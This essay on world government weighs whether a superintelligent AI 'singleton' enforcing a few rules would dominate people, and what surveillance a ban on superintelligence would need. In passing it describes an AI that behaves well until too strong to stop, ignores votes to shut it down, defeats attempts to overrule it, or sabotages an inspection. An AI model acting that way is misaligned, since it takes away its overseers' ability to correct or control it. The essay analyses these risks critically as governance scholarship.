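Defenders of the armed nuclear-ban authority cannot use Deudney's reply, because he rejects the monopoly of force itself. If his union would work, they also lose their best argument, that only a monopoly can prevent nuclear war.

Like the inspectorate, the union avoids most of the objections that depend on capacity. If one government became a tyranny, the others would still be independent and able to rearm. But as under Yunker's Union, individuals would be no safer from their own rulers.

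If Craig is right, a monopoly of force is necessary, but that does not make it safe. He takes the danger of inescapable tyranny seriously and says it is better to look for ways to prevent it than to rely on a plan that cannot work. The early federalists were trying to find such ways when they reached their impasse.

Using a device borrowed from Deudney, the authority could keep its monopoly of the weapons while several member governments each held part of the launch codes, so that it could not fire without their consent. This would make it harder for the authority to blackmail anyone, though its engineers would have the warheads and might in time find a way around the codes. It would also weaken the authority against a cheat, since any government with part of the codes could withhold its part to protect an ally.

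Both designs could fail irreversibly. Mutual restraint could break down into nuclear war, and Craig points out that survivors would learn the lesson too late. A monopolist of force could become a tyranny that no one was strong enough to remove. The choice depends partly on which failure is more likely, and Deudney regards the likelihood of nuclear use as essentially unknowable.

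## Would a single AI that enforced only a few rules be a despot?

Craig and Deudney disagree about whether peace requires a monopoly of force, but both have in mind a monopoly held by a human institution, whose officials may be corrupt or ambitious. Bostrom suggests that a machine could hold it without these failings. A superintelligent machine, one far more intelligent than any human, could be a singleton and still enforce only a few background conditions, for example to guarantee security. People might hardly notice it in their daily lives.

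Bostrom thinks such a machine would not necessarily behave like a large bureaucracy, which tends to be rigid, to micromanage and to expand its powers. Officials often want bigger departments because these bring higher pay and status, which might not motivate a machine. But Bostrom claims only that some singletons would lack these habits; others would have them, and a machine could have other reasons to expand its powers.

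### How few rules?

Bostrom is more explicit about self-limitation in an endnote to his 2014 book on superintelligence, where he imagines a singleton that voluntarily does nothing but enforce certain rules in international treaties, or libertarian principles. He presents this as one of many conceivable singletons, good and bad, and says that the likelihood of any particular kind is an empirical question.

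The two examples differ greatly in scope. A machine that enforced a treaty against nuclear weapons could leave national politics alone, but one that enforced libertarian principles might not, because strict libertarians regard taxation as theft. A machine that enforced that view would end most public schools and state pensions, even though it had only a few rules.

As with Cabrera's world government, how much a singleton would govern depends largely on why it is wanted, and Bostrom's reasons call for very different amounts of government. A singleton could prevent arms races, and it could stop a race to colonise space that would use up resources everyone might have shared. A few rules about weapons and spacecraft might be enough for both. It could also prevent extreme inequality, such as might arise if one state or small group used a new technology to seize most of the world's wealth, but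 this takes power over property. Finally, it could steer evolution away from terrible outcomes by changing which traits help members of the population to survive and reproduce, which might take power over who has children.

It is also unclear why a benevolent superintelligence should be limited to a few rules. One argument in the online discussion *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* is that people bind governments with fixed rules mainly because they do not fully trust them. Fixed rules sometimes give bad results, so it might be better to let a benevolent superintelligence do whatever was best in each case. One answer is that people also value governing themselves, even when somebody else would govern them better, and a benevolent machine could respect that. Still, if people do not trust the machine, limiting it to a short list of rules gives them little protection, because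 it could drop that limit at any time.

### If the singleton turns out badly

Bostrom accepts that a singleton could be bad, and that it would then ruin a whole civilisation, whereas the damage from a bad state is mostly confined to that state. He points out that other countries may overtake a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, and that they may invade it or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate. New technology eventually reaches it from abroad, and the example of more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of this would help against a bad singleton, which might last forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge.

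Somin and Caplan make several of the same points about world government. Bostrom answers that a good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping different kinds of society within itself, as "an internal ecology".

A machine with few rules could easily allow variety among societies, since, like the armed nuclear-ban authority, it would leave countries to govern themselves. Variety protects people fairly well against their own governments' mistakes, but much less against the machine's, because every society would be subject to it. There would be no second singleton to overtake it or show a better way of running the world.

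Bostrom's answer also assumes that the singleton is good, but the danger comes from bad ones. A bad singleton would have little reason to preserve societies that might inspire opposition. If a good singleton went bad gradually, people in the freer societies might notice and object, but they could not make it change.

### The kindly master

A more fundamental objection applies even to a machine that never does anything wrong. Republican political theorists think people are unfree whenever somebody has unchecked power over them, however gently that person uses it. In Persuasion's *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit, the philosopher most closely associated with this view, gives the Roman example of a slave whose master is so kind and gullible that the slave can do almost anything. The Romans still considered the slave unfree, because he acted only with the master's permission.

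Pettit says that American colonists made a similar complaint in the 1760s. The British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, which had taxed printed paper in the colonies, but declared that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. Bostrom's machine would be in much the same position. Countries would make their own laws about schools, marriage and trade, but only as long as the machine let them.

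Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines domination more exactly. An agent dominates a person in some choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Such power is clearly objectionable when it extends to the basic liberties, which are the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and getting access to material resources. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

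By this standard, the inspectorate described earlier would not dominate anyone in the objectionable sense, because it could interfere only with building nuclear weapons, which is not a basic liberty. A singleton is different even if it enforces the same single rule. Under Bostrom's definition, it must be able to control taxation and the allocation of territory, which gives it power over what people own and where they live. If nobody can check that power, it extends to basic liberties even if the singleton never uses it.

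Hardly noticing the machine would not make people free. Pettit says that someone who learns only afterwards that another had such power over them was unfree all along. People who knew nothing of the machine might live without fear, but they could not object to its power or try to limit it.

### Is interference what matters?

Many liberals would reply that if the machine leaves people alone, they are free. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaiah Berlin made this theory of liberty as the absence of interference famous, and Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner revived the republican view largely to correct it. Hamilton (2025) names Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer among the theory's present defenders in *Digital Domination*.

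Carter and Kramer think that the theory can explain most of what is wrong with the slave's position. A master with unlimited power may well use it sooner or later, and a slave who flatters the master to prevent this has already lost the option of speaking frankly. On their view, a person's freedom depends on how probable interference is. Kramer imagines a giant who is strong and clever enough to rule his neighbours easily, but has no wish to and goes off to live alone in the hills. If there is almost no chance that he will change his mind, the neighbours are hardly less free because of him.

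Pettit grants that people should worry more about power that is more likely to be used, but he thinks the power itself gives them a separate reason for complaint. Niko Kolodny and Thomas Simpson argue that, on this view, everyone would always be unfree, since enough people could always gang up on anybody. Pettit replies that an agent dominates someone only if it already exists and knows it has the power to interfere. Suppose someone walks into a café full of hostile racists. The customers dominate the newcomer if each of them knows that the others would join in. If they are equally hostile but none of them knows that the others are, there is only a danger that they will come to dominate the newcomer.

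If Pettit is right, a singleton would make a real difference to people's freedom. All the other countries together could overpower Denmark today, but they do not form a single agent that could decide to do it. A singleton would be such an agent, and a superintelligent one would surely know that it had this power.

An AI that enforced only a few rules could also free people from some of the powers that dominate them now. Danes already live at the mercy of several governments with nuclear weapons, and an AI that enforced a nuclear ban would end that. A republican has to compare domination by several governments that partly check one another with domination by one AI that nobody can check.

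The liberal reply is persuasive if the chance of abuse is negligible. Most people would probably prefer a machine that was certain to leave them alone to nine governments that might bomb them. But Kramer can stipulate that the giant is gentle, while people under a singleton would have to judge the machine by its behaviour. Nobody has experience of such a machine, and one that intended to abuse its power later might behave well until it was too strong to stop. So even someone who cares only about interference has a reason to want checks on the machine, unless there is another way to find out what it will do.

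### Can a machine be anyone's master?

In the 2014 endnote, Bostrom compares one possible kind of singleton to an extra law of nature. Laws of nature such as gravity constrain everyone, but we don't consider them despots. An argument that Hamilton attributes to Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram would support the comparison. They think government by algorithm could reduce domination, because algorithms have no will and so cannot be dominating agents. Algorithms also leave less to the discretion of officials, whose judgement varies with mood, hunger and pride.

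This is plausible for a simple device, such as a lock that opens only for the right key, but much less so for a singleton, which must be able to defeat any threat, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. Some agents carry out ready-made plans, like lifeguards on a beach, while others make new plans as circumstances change, like the town council that hires the lifeguards. A singleton could not have a ready-made plan for every possible threat, so it would have to be more like the council. In any case, Pettit thinks even the lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

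Sparks and Jayaram themselves add a condition. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge the decisions, and the algorithm must not "simply transmit the will of its creators". Hamilton argues that the algorithms behind online advertising and social media already fail this sort of test, because they can influence what people think and how they vote, while users have very little power over the algorithms or the companies that own them. If a company secretly controlled a singleton in the same way, the company's executives would be despots who ruled through the machine.

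Kolodny offers a different reason to think that a machine is not a master. He thinks the main wrong in slavery and caste is that one person ranks below another. As Pettit reports, he holds that only individual human beings can be ranked this way. He calls it "a kind of category mistake" to think of a person as inferior to a collective body. A machine is not an individual human being either, so presumably nobody could be its inferior in Kolodny's sense. People under a machine might even be more equal than people under a king, since no human being would rank above the rest.

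This is an advantage over a human ruler, and people might find a machine's rule less humiliating. But Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power can be objectionable even when rank is not involved. He also thinks inequalities of power are less objectionable if they are limited to certain contexts or easy to escape. A machine that enforced only a few rules would interfere only in certain contexts, but nobody could escape its power.

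### A superintelligence with a constitution

Bostrom's machine would limit itself. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligent system limited by law, with authority over one area, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. National and local governments would keep all their other powers. Human institutions could suspend, replace or dissolve the system, and its mandate would expire unless they periodically renewed it. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to fulfil its mandate, but still concludes that it would dominate the people it served.

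The argument starts from institutions that people can control, such as a central bank. Legislators can restrain it because they can tell whether it is meeting its inflation target and can change its mandate if it is not. If an AI were far more capable than its overseers, they might keep the legal right to overrule it but be unable to do so in practice. Republican theorists usually respond to domination by reforming the institution responsible, but a better constitution would not remove domination that came from this gap in ability.

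Rost adds that several safeguards would fail at the same time. The checks on a central bank work independently, so even if the bank explains its reasoning badly, its governor still has to answer questions in parliament, and politicians can appoint somebody else. The overseers of a superintelligence might be unable to follow its reasoning, and then they would also be unable to judge its answers or tell when it deserved a penalty.

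One objection is that standards designed for human governments will inevitably condemn a superhuman one. Rost replies that the standards do not condemn everything, since existing institutions meet some of them and strain others. This is reasonable, but Rost is too quick to infer uncontrolled power from greater intelligence. A brilliant system with no weapons, money or control over its own electricity supply might be easy to switch off, at least for a while. The conclusion that the system's power is uncontrolled is much more secure for a singleton, which by definition can defeat any attempt to overrule it that threatens its supremacy.

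### Wendt's conditions: revolt and consent

Wendt's main reply to the fear of despotism was that people would revolt against a world state that did not recognise them as equals. A singleton can prevent any internal threat to its supremacy, so no revolt could overthrow it while it remained a singleton. A human dictatorship might lose this ability if its officials quarrelled or its soldiers changed sides. An AI that did its own enforcing would not depend on officials or soldiers, so its subjects would have to wait for it to break down or make a serious mistake.

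Wendt also thought that rulers might reform, because they want respect and find coercion burdensome. This is an argument about human psychology. A machine might not want anyone's respect, and if robots and software did the work, coercion might be very little burden to it.

Wendt's other condition, that a world state should form by consent, is easier for a singleton to meet. Bostrom thinks support for a singleton could grow gradually as coordination problems worsened. A catastrophe could speed this up, just as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But a singleton could also arise without anyone's consent if one project gained a decisive lead in a technology such as artificial intelligence and stopped everyone else from catching up.

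*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that some experts expect a lead of this kind, because they think that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, even a small lead will grow until nobody can close it. The leading country could then develop weapons that disabled its opponents' defences with little loss to itself. Wendt dismissed the danger of world conquest because even the United States could not manage it, but a country with such weapons would be able to.

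Some of these experts hope that democracies will win the race and then offer China a bargain. China would give up developing the most advanced AI in return for a share of the technology's peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs. The terms might be generous, but China would accept them because it had already lost, whereas Wendt had in mind a gradual and voluntary union.

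The other experts whom Amadori and colleagues survey doubt that anyone would get this far. Some expect humanity to lose control of superintelligent AI, which would then need nobody's consent. Others expect AI to replace much human work without giving any country the power to overwhelm the rest. If the second group is right, an AI race is unlikely to produce a singleton, though countries might still create one by agreement.

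Even if everyone consented at the start, they could not withdraw their consent later. The periodic renewal in Rost's constitution is meant to solve this problem, but a vote against renewal would matter only if the system then shut down, and a singleton could ignore the vote and keep running.

### Cabrera's condition: institutions that can bind the ruler

Cabrera wants elections, courts and regional armies to restrain a world government. A singleton could have at least the elections and courts if it were a democratic world republic. Bostrom says that the inhabitants or their representatives could then decide what it does. Its courts could overrule its president, and its voters could replace its legislators, while the republic as a whole still had no rival. The decision-making agency at the highest level would be the whole system, and each part could be subject to the others. Such a republic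 would have no single master, though it might still mistreat a minority.

Cabrera's regional armies are harder to reconcile with a singleton. If two regions could defeat the centre, the centre alone would not be a singleton, though the regions and the centre together might be one as long as they reliably acted together against any threat to the whole.

A single machine cannot be a singleton if other institutions can force it to obey. If a court and the armies backing it could compel the machine to change its conduct, they would be a threat to its supremacy that it could not prevent. If they could not compel it, it would obey them only when it chose to. A machine might serve a democratic singleton as a central bank serves a state, but somebody else would have to be able to overrule it.

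The AI might choose to obey. AI researchers call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down, and Rost allows that a superintelligence might reason its way to being corrigible because it valued keeping people's trust. The Roman dictators, who received full authority in an emergency for no more than six months, offer a human precedent. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned.

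But Cincinnatus lived among Romans who expected him to resign and could have punished him if he had refused. Nobody could punish a singleton. If it obeyed a court order, people would be better off than under one that ignored it, but in Pettit's terms they would still have a very kind master.

### Deudney's condition: no monopolist

A machine singleton would fail Deudney's test most clearly, because his design is meant to prevent anyone from having that much power. His nuclear union would not be a singleton, because it could not tax people or redraw borders, and its members could leave.

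The singleton that comes closest to what Deudney wants is one of Bostrom's examples, a moral code that people enforce on one another. The code might tell its followers to favour one another. As more people adopted it, staying outside would become a greater disadvantage, until everyone joined. There would be no ruler, and each person would be both an enforcer and a subject. But dissenters would still not be free, because anyone who broke the code would face all the others at once, and each enforcer would know that the rest would join in, like the customers in Pettit's café.

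Another way to avoid a monopolist, Rost suggests, is to have several superintelligent systems with different objectives check one another. If any of them could block the others, this would be fairly close to a negarchy. No one system would be a singleton, though together they might be one if they could agree to act against any outside threat.

The systems' power over one another would not necessarily protect people, any more than the restraints in Deudney's American union protected slaves. Several AI systems might prevent any one of them from ruling the world and still agree on how to treat people. To be safe from such an agreement, people would need their own power to block the systems' actions, and the systems alone would then no longer be a singleton.

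## How much surveillance does a short list of rules require?

An AI that rarely interfered with anyone would still have to know when somebody was breaking its rules. How closely it watched people would depend less on the number of rules than on how many people could break each one, how easy a breach would be to see, and how much harm one breach would do.

An authority with a hundred rules about the design of airliners could enforce them by inspecting a handful of manufacturers. An authority whose only rule was that nobody may hit a child would have to monitor every home, because almost any adult can break that rule and most breaches happen in private. The airliner authority has more rules but needs much less surveillance.

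The harm a breach does determines how many breaches an authority can safely miss. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom points out that dangerous levels of greenhouse gases take a long time to build up, so a government can hold polluters to account afterwards and let a few escape. But punishment comes too late when the rule is against destroying cities, so the authority has to stop nearly everyone who tries.

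### Nuclear inspection before and after Iraq

A nuclear bomb does enormous harm, but so few plants can make the material for one that inspectors can watch places instead of people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which uses nuclear inspection as a model for controlling AI, reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities. The agency has about 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Many cities have more cameras. Deudney's nuclear union relies on the same scarcity of material.

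Until the 1990s, inspectors mainly checked material that governments had declared, to make sure none of it went missing. This works only if governments declare everything. In 1991, soon after the Gulf War, the IAEA discovered that Iraq, which had accepted inspection, had an extensive secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work took place at inspected sites, in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history of the reforms that followed.

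The agency already had the right to ask for "special inspections" elsewhere. But Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, notes that the agency has sought one over a suspected undeclared activity only once, in North Korea in 1993. The power came to seem more exceptional the longer it went unused.

The IAEA and its members spent five years reviewing the system and in 1997 agreed on the Model Additional Protocol. According to *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, inspectors now had to be able to detect undeclared material and activities, as well as any diversion of declared material. The Protocol lets them visit more places, interview the people who work there, and take samples that may contain traces of nuclear material.

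The rule had not changed, but the agency needed wider access to enforce it, because counting declared material does not show that a country has hidden nothing. To show that, inspectors must look in many places where there is probably nothing to find. Even with this wider access, most people will never meet a nuclear inspector.

The Protocol is also voluntary, and 138 states had put it into effect by December 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A world authority enforcing a nuclear ban could hardly leave it optional, because governments with something to hide would have the most reason to refuse.

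### A bomb that anyone could make

Bostrom imagines a history in which nuclear weapons were easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that anyone can set one off with glass, a metal object and a battery. The US government could ban nuclear physics, but the physicists would try to guess why, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. It could confiscate glass, but broken pieces would lie around for years. After the loss of a few cities, Bostrom expects governments to pay informers, raid homes, monitor digital activity continuously and perhaps execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario, because law and order might collapse instead.

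A world authority in this history could have the same single rule as the nuclear-ban authority, but it would have to watch everyone because the physics is different.

Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP for over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though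 he does not claim that it is true.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, whom no threat of punishment would deter. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people. If the police stopped 99 percent of them, the remaining 80 could still destroy 80 cities. To do better, states would need what he calls *preventive policing*, the ability to watch everyone closely enough to intervene while somebody is still preparing an attack.

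To show what this might involve, he describes a "freedom tag" that everybody wears around the neck. It has cameras and microphones pointing in several directions and sends encrypted video and sound to a computer, where AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the video and may question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them, as they can in most rooms and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation requires them.

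Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP if it cost about $140 per person a year. For eight billion people, that would come to about $1.1 trillion a year, less than half of what governments now spend on their armed forces. He thinks the system might save money by reducing ordinary crime. But he does not show that anyone could build it for $140 per person a year.

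A world authority might let national governments run the tags, but it could not allow any of them to refuse. Bostrom compares a state that refused because its constitution protected privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. So an authority with one rule would have to override national constitutions that protect privacy. Walzer's worry about communities that need to keep their distance hardly applied to the nuclear ban, but it would apply everywhere under this rule, because even an Amish farmer would have to wear a camera.

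Bostrom has serious reservations about such surveillance. It could help despots prevent rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. People who knew that everything they did was recorded might become blandly conventional. He argues that the possibility of a vulnerable world is one more reason to build such powers, but does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

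Bostrom also points out that the system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning. Governments might therefore build it in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", with some risk that somebody would use the system to impose totalitarian rule. For a republican, the loss of freedom would begin as soon as the system was ready, even if nobody misused it.

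Less drastic options exist as long as the dangerous activity requires something scarce. For example, governments could require people to order DNA from a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Bostrom would also discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because it could lead to smaller plants that are easier to hide. Both measures would spare most people from surveillance, but they require an added rule about DNA machines or about research. An authority with slightly more rules can therefore monitor far fewer people.

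### What a ban on superintelligence would have to watch

In 2011 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building an "AI Nanny", a powerful but limited AI that would keep the world under control while people worked out how to create superintelligence safely. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) describes it as having "mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers". It would delay the arrival of much more intelligent machines or prevent it forever.

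The Nanny's main purpose is narrow, but if somebody could build a superintelligence on ordinary computers, the Nanny would need to know what people were doing on all of them. Encryption would offer little protection if the Nanny used something like Bostrom's tags, which would show what people typed and what was on their screens.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would enforce a similar ban with human inspectors. Their draft agreement forbids members to develop superintelligence or let anyone in their territory do so. Because nobody can reliably predict what an AI system can do before training it, they limit the computing power used in training. They count the arithmetic operations used (FLOP) and measure groups of chips against Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

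| Activity | Limit | What the agreement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new AI system | Below 10²² operations | Nothing |
| Training a new AI system | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | An advance report with all code and data, and approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training a new AI system | Above 10²⁴ operations | A ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
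| Further training of an older system | Above 10²³ operations | A ban |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | A declared site under continuous monitoring |
| Making AI chips | Any number | Tracking from the factory until installation |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or helps people evade inspection | Any amount | A ban or monitoring, with interviews of researchers and checks on where they work |

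An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under it would track the chips and coordinate inspections, and both countries would also use their own intelligence agencies. Any member could request a short-notice inspection, which the council would have to approve. Military and intelligence data centres might get lighter checks, although a government that wanted to cheat could easily do it there.

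The limits on chips and training fit together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Those chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues kept the training limits in their 2026 conference version, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats them.

Finding a group of 16 chips is much harder than finding a uranium plant. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares data centres of different sizes. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can recognise. One with 1,000 uses the kind of chillers found at hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container with nothing unusual on the outside. Satellites therefore become unreliable below about 10,000 chips, which is roughly 600 times the agreement's limit. Intelligence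 agencies may do better than the public research behind these figures. But Koopmanschap and Barten also think that about a million AI chips may have no traceable owner. If each was as powerful as an H100, they would make more than 60,000 groups of 16.

Inspectors would have to investigate people to find most of these, by checking sales records, paying informants and questioning technicians. They faced a similar need after Iraq, when watching the declared sites was no longer enough.

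### Why the monitoring would spread to researchers

Better training methods would make even this harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, the authority would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and a fifth of a chip after four. MIRI says an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so by then the limit would cover some home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor these and think it would be wrong to try.

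The agreement would instead restrict research, so that the limit on chips would not have to fall so fast. As in Bostrom's examples, a second rule is meant to keep the first from reaching everyone. But the second rule is also hard to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) estimates that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind two leading AI models. The agreement would let people keep that many chips without monitoring, and Scher calls that quantity "effectively undetectable".

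Scher lists 28 ways to enforce the restrictions, though he warns that some may be undesirable. They include rewards for whistleblowers, international search warrants, lie detectors, sting operations, and monitoring software on researchers' work computers. These would intrude deeply into some people's lives, but probably not many. Scher puts the number of relevant researchers in the thousands or tens of thousands, a tiny fraction of those who would have to wear Bostrom's tags.

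An authority could also tolerate a few breaches, because one forbidden experiment seldom does much harm. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would by itself cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, the limit would take at least 40 years to fall to the level of a home computer, instead of four. This estimate is very rough, because a single breakthrough might save several years of work and AI systems are taking over more of the research. Inspectors would have fewer qualms about spying on an AI than on a person, but anyone can copy an AI, and small ones run on home computers.

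Monitoring might have to improve even if research stopped completely. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that pause AI development while computing power keeps growing. As it grows, a country that cheats can catch up with the most advanced systems sooner, which leaves its rival less time to respond. The pause can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In one example it can last about 19 months, or almost 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The MIRI draft lets the council cap chip production, which could slow this process, but the cap would be another rule.

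### Can monitoring reveal only breaches?

Critics of surveillance object that a system built to enforce one rule can enforce any other. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory home cameras that the police may switch on only with a warrant. The police might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there if someone worse took power.

The objection is much stronger for some devices than for others. A radiation detector finds only radioactive material, so a tyrant who took over the IAEA's detectors could not use them to find dissidents. Bostrom's tags record everything, so a tyrant could use them to enforce a ban on criticising the government as easily as a ban on bombs. Monitoring AI chips is somewhere in between. A power meter in a data centre reveals little about anyone's private life, but Scher also considers monitoring what people ask AI systems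 to do, to detect forbidden research, and those conversations can reveal a great deal.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers and chips. They reply that the danger is greater without an agreement, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. This is a good reason to accept some surveillance if such a machine is likely to arrive soon, but it gives us no reason to think that governments would dismantle the monitoring afterwards.

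Another reply is that inspectors can learn whether someone has broken a rule without learning much else. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors waited outside certain former missile factories. They could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile, but they could not go inside.

Computers might allow something similar. Scher suggests that an AI could read all of a company's code and tell the inspectors only whether it contained forbidden research. Koopmanschap and Barten mention cryptographic methods that would let a data centre prove what training it had done without revealing the details. Bostrom's version, "structured transparency", would require several independent parties to agree before the system could operate, and would give officials only the information they needed. He sees no fundamental obstacle but does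 not say how likely anyone is to achieve it.

These methods work best when a breach has a simple, measurable sign, such as the size of a missile or the number of operations in a training run. They work less well for a rule against research that "materially advances" towards superintelligence, because somebody has to interpret that phrase. Scher points out that inspectors would also have to confirm that the reviewing AI checked everything, was competent, and was not sabotaging the inspection.

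Mistakes would matter more if the system watched everyone. Suppose Bostrom's tags wrongly flagged one person in a million each day. Officers would then investigate about 8,000 innocent people every day.

Cryptographic proofs also do little against the kind of cheating Iraq practised. A data centre can prove what its declared chips have done, but the proof gives no information about undeclared chips in a warehouse. To find those, inspectors still need informants, warrants and searches, which are much harder to limit to guilty people.

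Finally, whoever can change the software can change what it reports. A scale at a factory gate can only measure weight, but a program that analyses code or video could be updated to report a new offence. Requiring several parties to approve each update would help only if at least one of them objected to misuse. The United States and China might well block each other's attempts to spy on their companies, but neither would necessarily object if the other used the system against its own citizens. The draft also leaves much of the domestic enforcement to each country's government.

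## Have authorities with few powers kept to them?

The draft ban on superintelligence starts with one prohibition but soon needs others, first on groups of chips and then on research. World federalists were already arguing in the 1940s about whether a world authority could avoid this kind of growth. One camp wanted to limit its powers to war and weapons, while the other wanted wider powers because it thought peace without justice would not last.

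Nobody has set up either kind of world authority, but many federations and international organisations began with limited powers, and researchers have measured what happened to them. The federations mostly centralised, while organisations with a single task mostly stayed narrow. But these organisations were also weak, and their members could leave.

### Peace with or without justice

Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, spoke for the first camp. During the Second World War he advised Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war. In 1944 Stimson told him to go home and "figure out a way to stop the next war", as Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff recount in *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter* (2020). Clark decided that countries should disarm completely under a world government with limited powers.

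The other camp's best-known plan came from a committee led by Robert Hutchins, chancellor of the University of Chicago. Its *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (1948) declared earth, water, air and energy the common property of humankind, and gave the world government powers over trade, taxes and migration. Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* calls the Chicago draft maximalist because it aimed at both peace and justice, and calls Clark's later plan minimalist.

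The Chicago committee had a strong case, because a government that only prevents violence protects whatever arrangement exists when it begins. In 1948 that included European rule over most of Africa. Under a minimal authority, Kenyans and Algerians would have lost the option of fighting for independence without gaining another way to get it, and sooner or later they would probably have fought the peacekeepers.

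The United States and the Soviet Union might have agreed that neither wanted to be destroyed, even though they could never have agreed on what justice required. Baratta reports that Clark thought governments would accept a practical plan for peace because peace was a common interest. But his allies found it hard to keep justice out. The United World Federalists concentrated their campaign on armaments, yet they defined peace as "the presence of justice, of law, of order" as well as the absence of war.

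The disagreement was partly about what would happen to an authority limited to weapons. If the Chicago committee was right, such an authority would either collapse because of grievances it had no power to settle or acquire the power to settle them.

### The limits Clark and Sohn wrote down

Clark worked out the details with Louis Sohn, a professor at Harvard Law School. Their book, *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), rewrites the United Nations Charter article by article. Countries would disarm over ten years, until a UN peace force was the only army left. The world's people would elect the General Assembly, and the plan would abolish the Security Council and its veto. The resulting authority is roughly the armed one described in earlier sections, but with powers over all weapons instead of only nuclear ones.

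Clark and Sohn proposed several limits on the United Nations. The charter would list the organisation's powers, and any power not granted would stay with the member nations and their peoples. A bill of rights would protect individuals against the United Nations. No country's people would have to pay more than 2.5 percent of their national product in any year, according to Clark, whom Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff quote in *A New United Nations Funding Mechanism* (2020). The peace force would have between 200,000 and 600,000 members, according to Johnstone's *Why We Need an International Standing Civilian Protection Service*.

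The ceiling on revenue was very high. World income was about $79.8 trillion in 2017, so a ceiling of 2.5 percent would have allowed about $2 trillion. That is more than all governments spent on their armed forces in 2018, and about forty times what the whole United Nations system received in 2016. Lopez-Claros and colleagues, who have updated the plan, estimate that a force of 800,000 would cost about $150 billion a year, or less than 0.2 percent of world income. An authority could therefore raise more than ten times what it needed for its army without exceeding the ceiling.

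Clark and Sohn had other uses for some of the money. Bingham (1959), in *World Peace Through World Law by Grenville Clark and Louis B. Sohn*, lists the new annexes to the charter, including one that sets up a World Development Authority. The Assembly would also approve the budgets of all the UN's specialised agencies, which deal with matters such as health and food, and become their main funder. It could not make laws on these subjects, but paying for most of the agencies' work would give it a good deal of influence over them.

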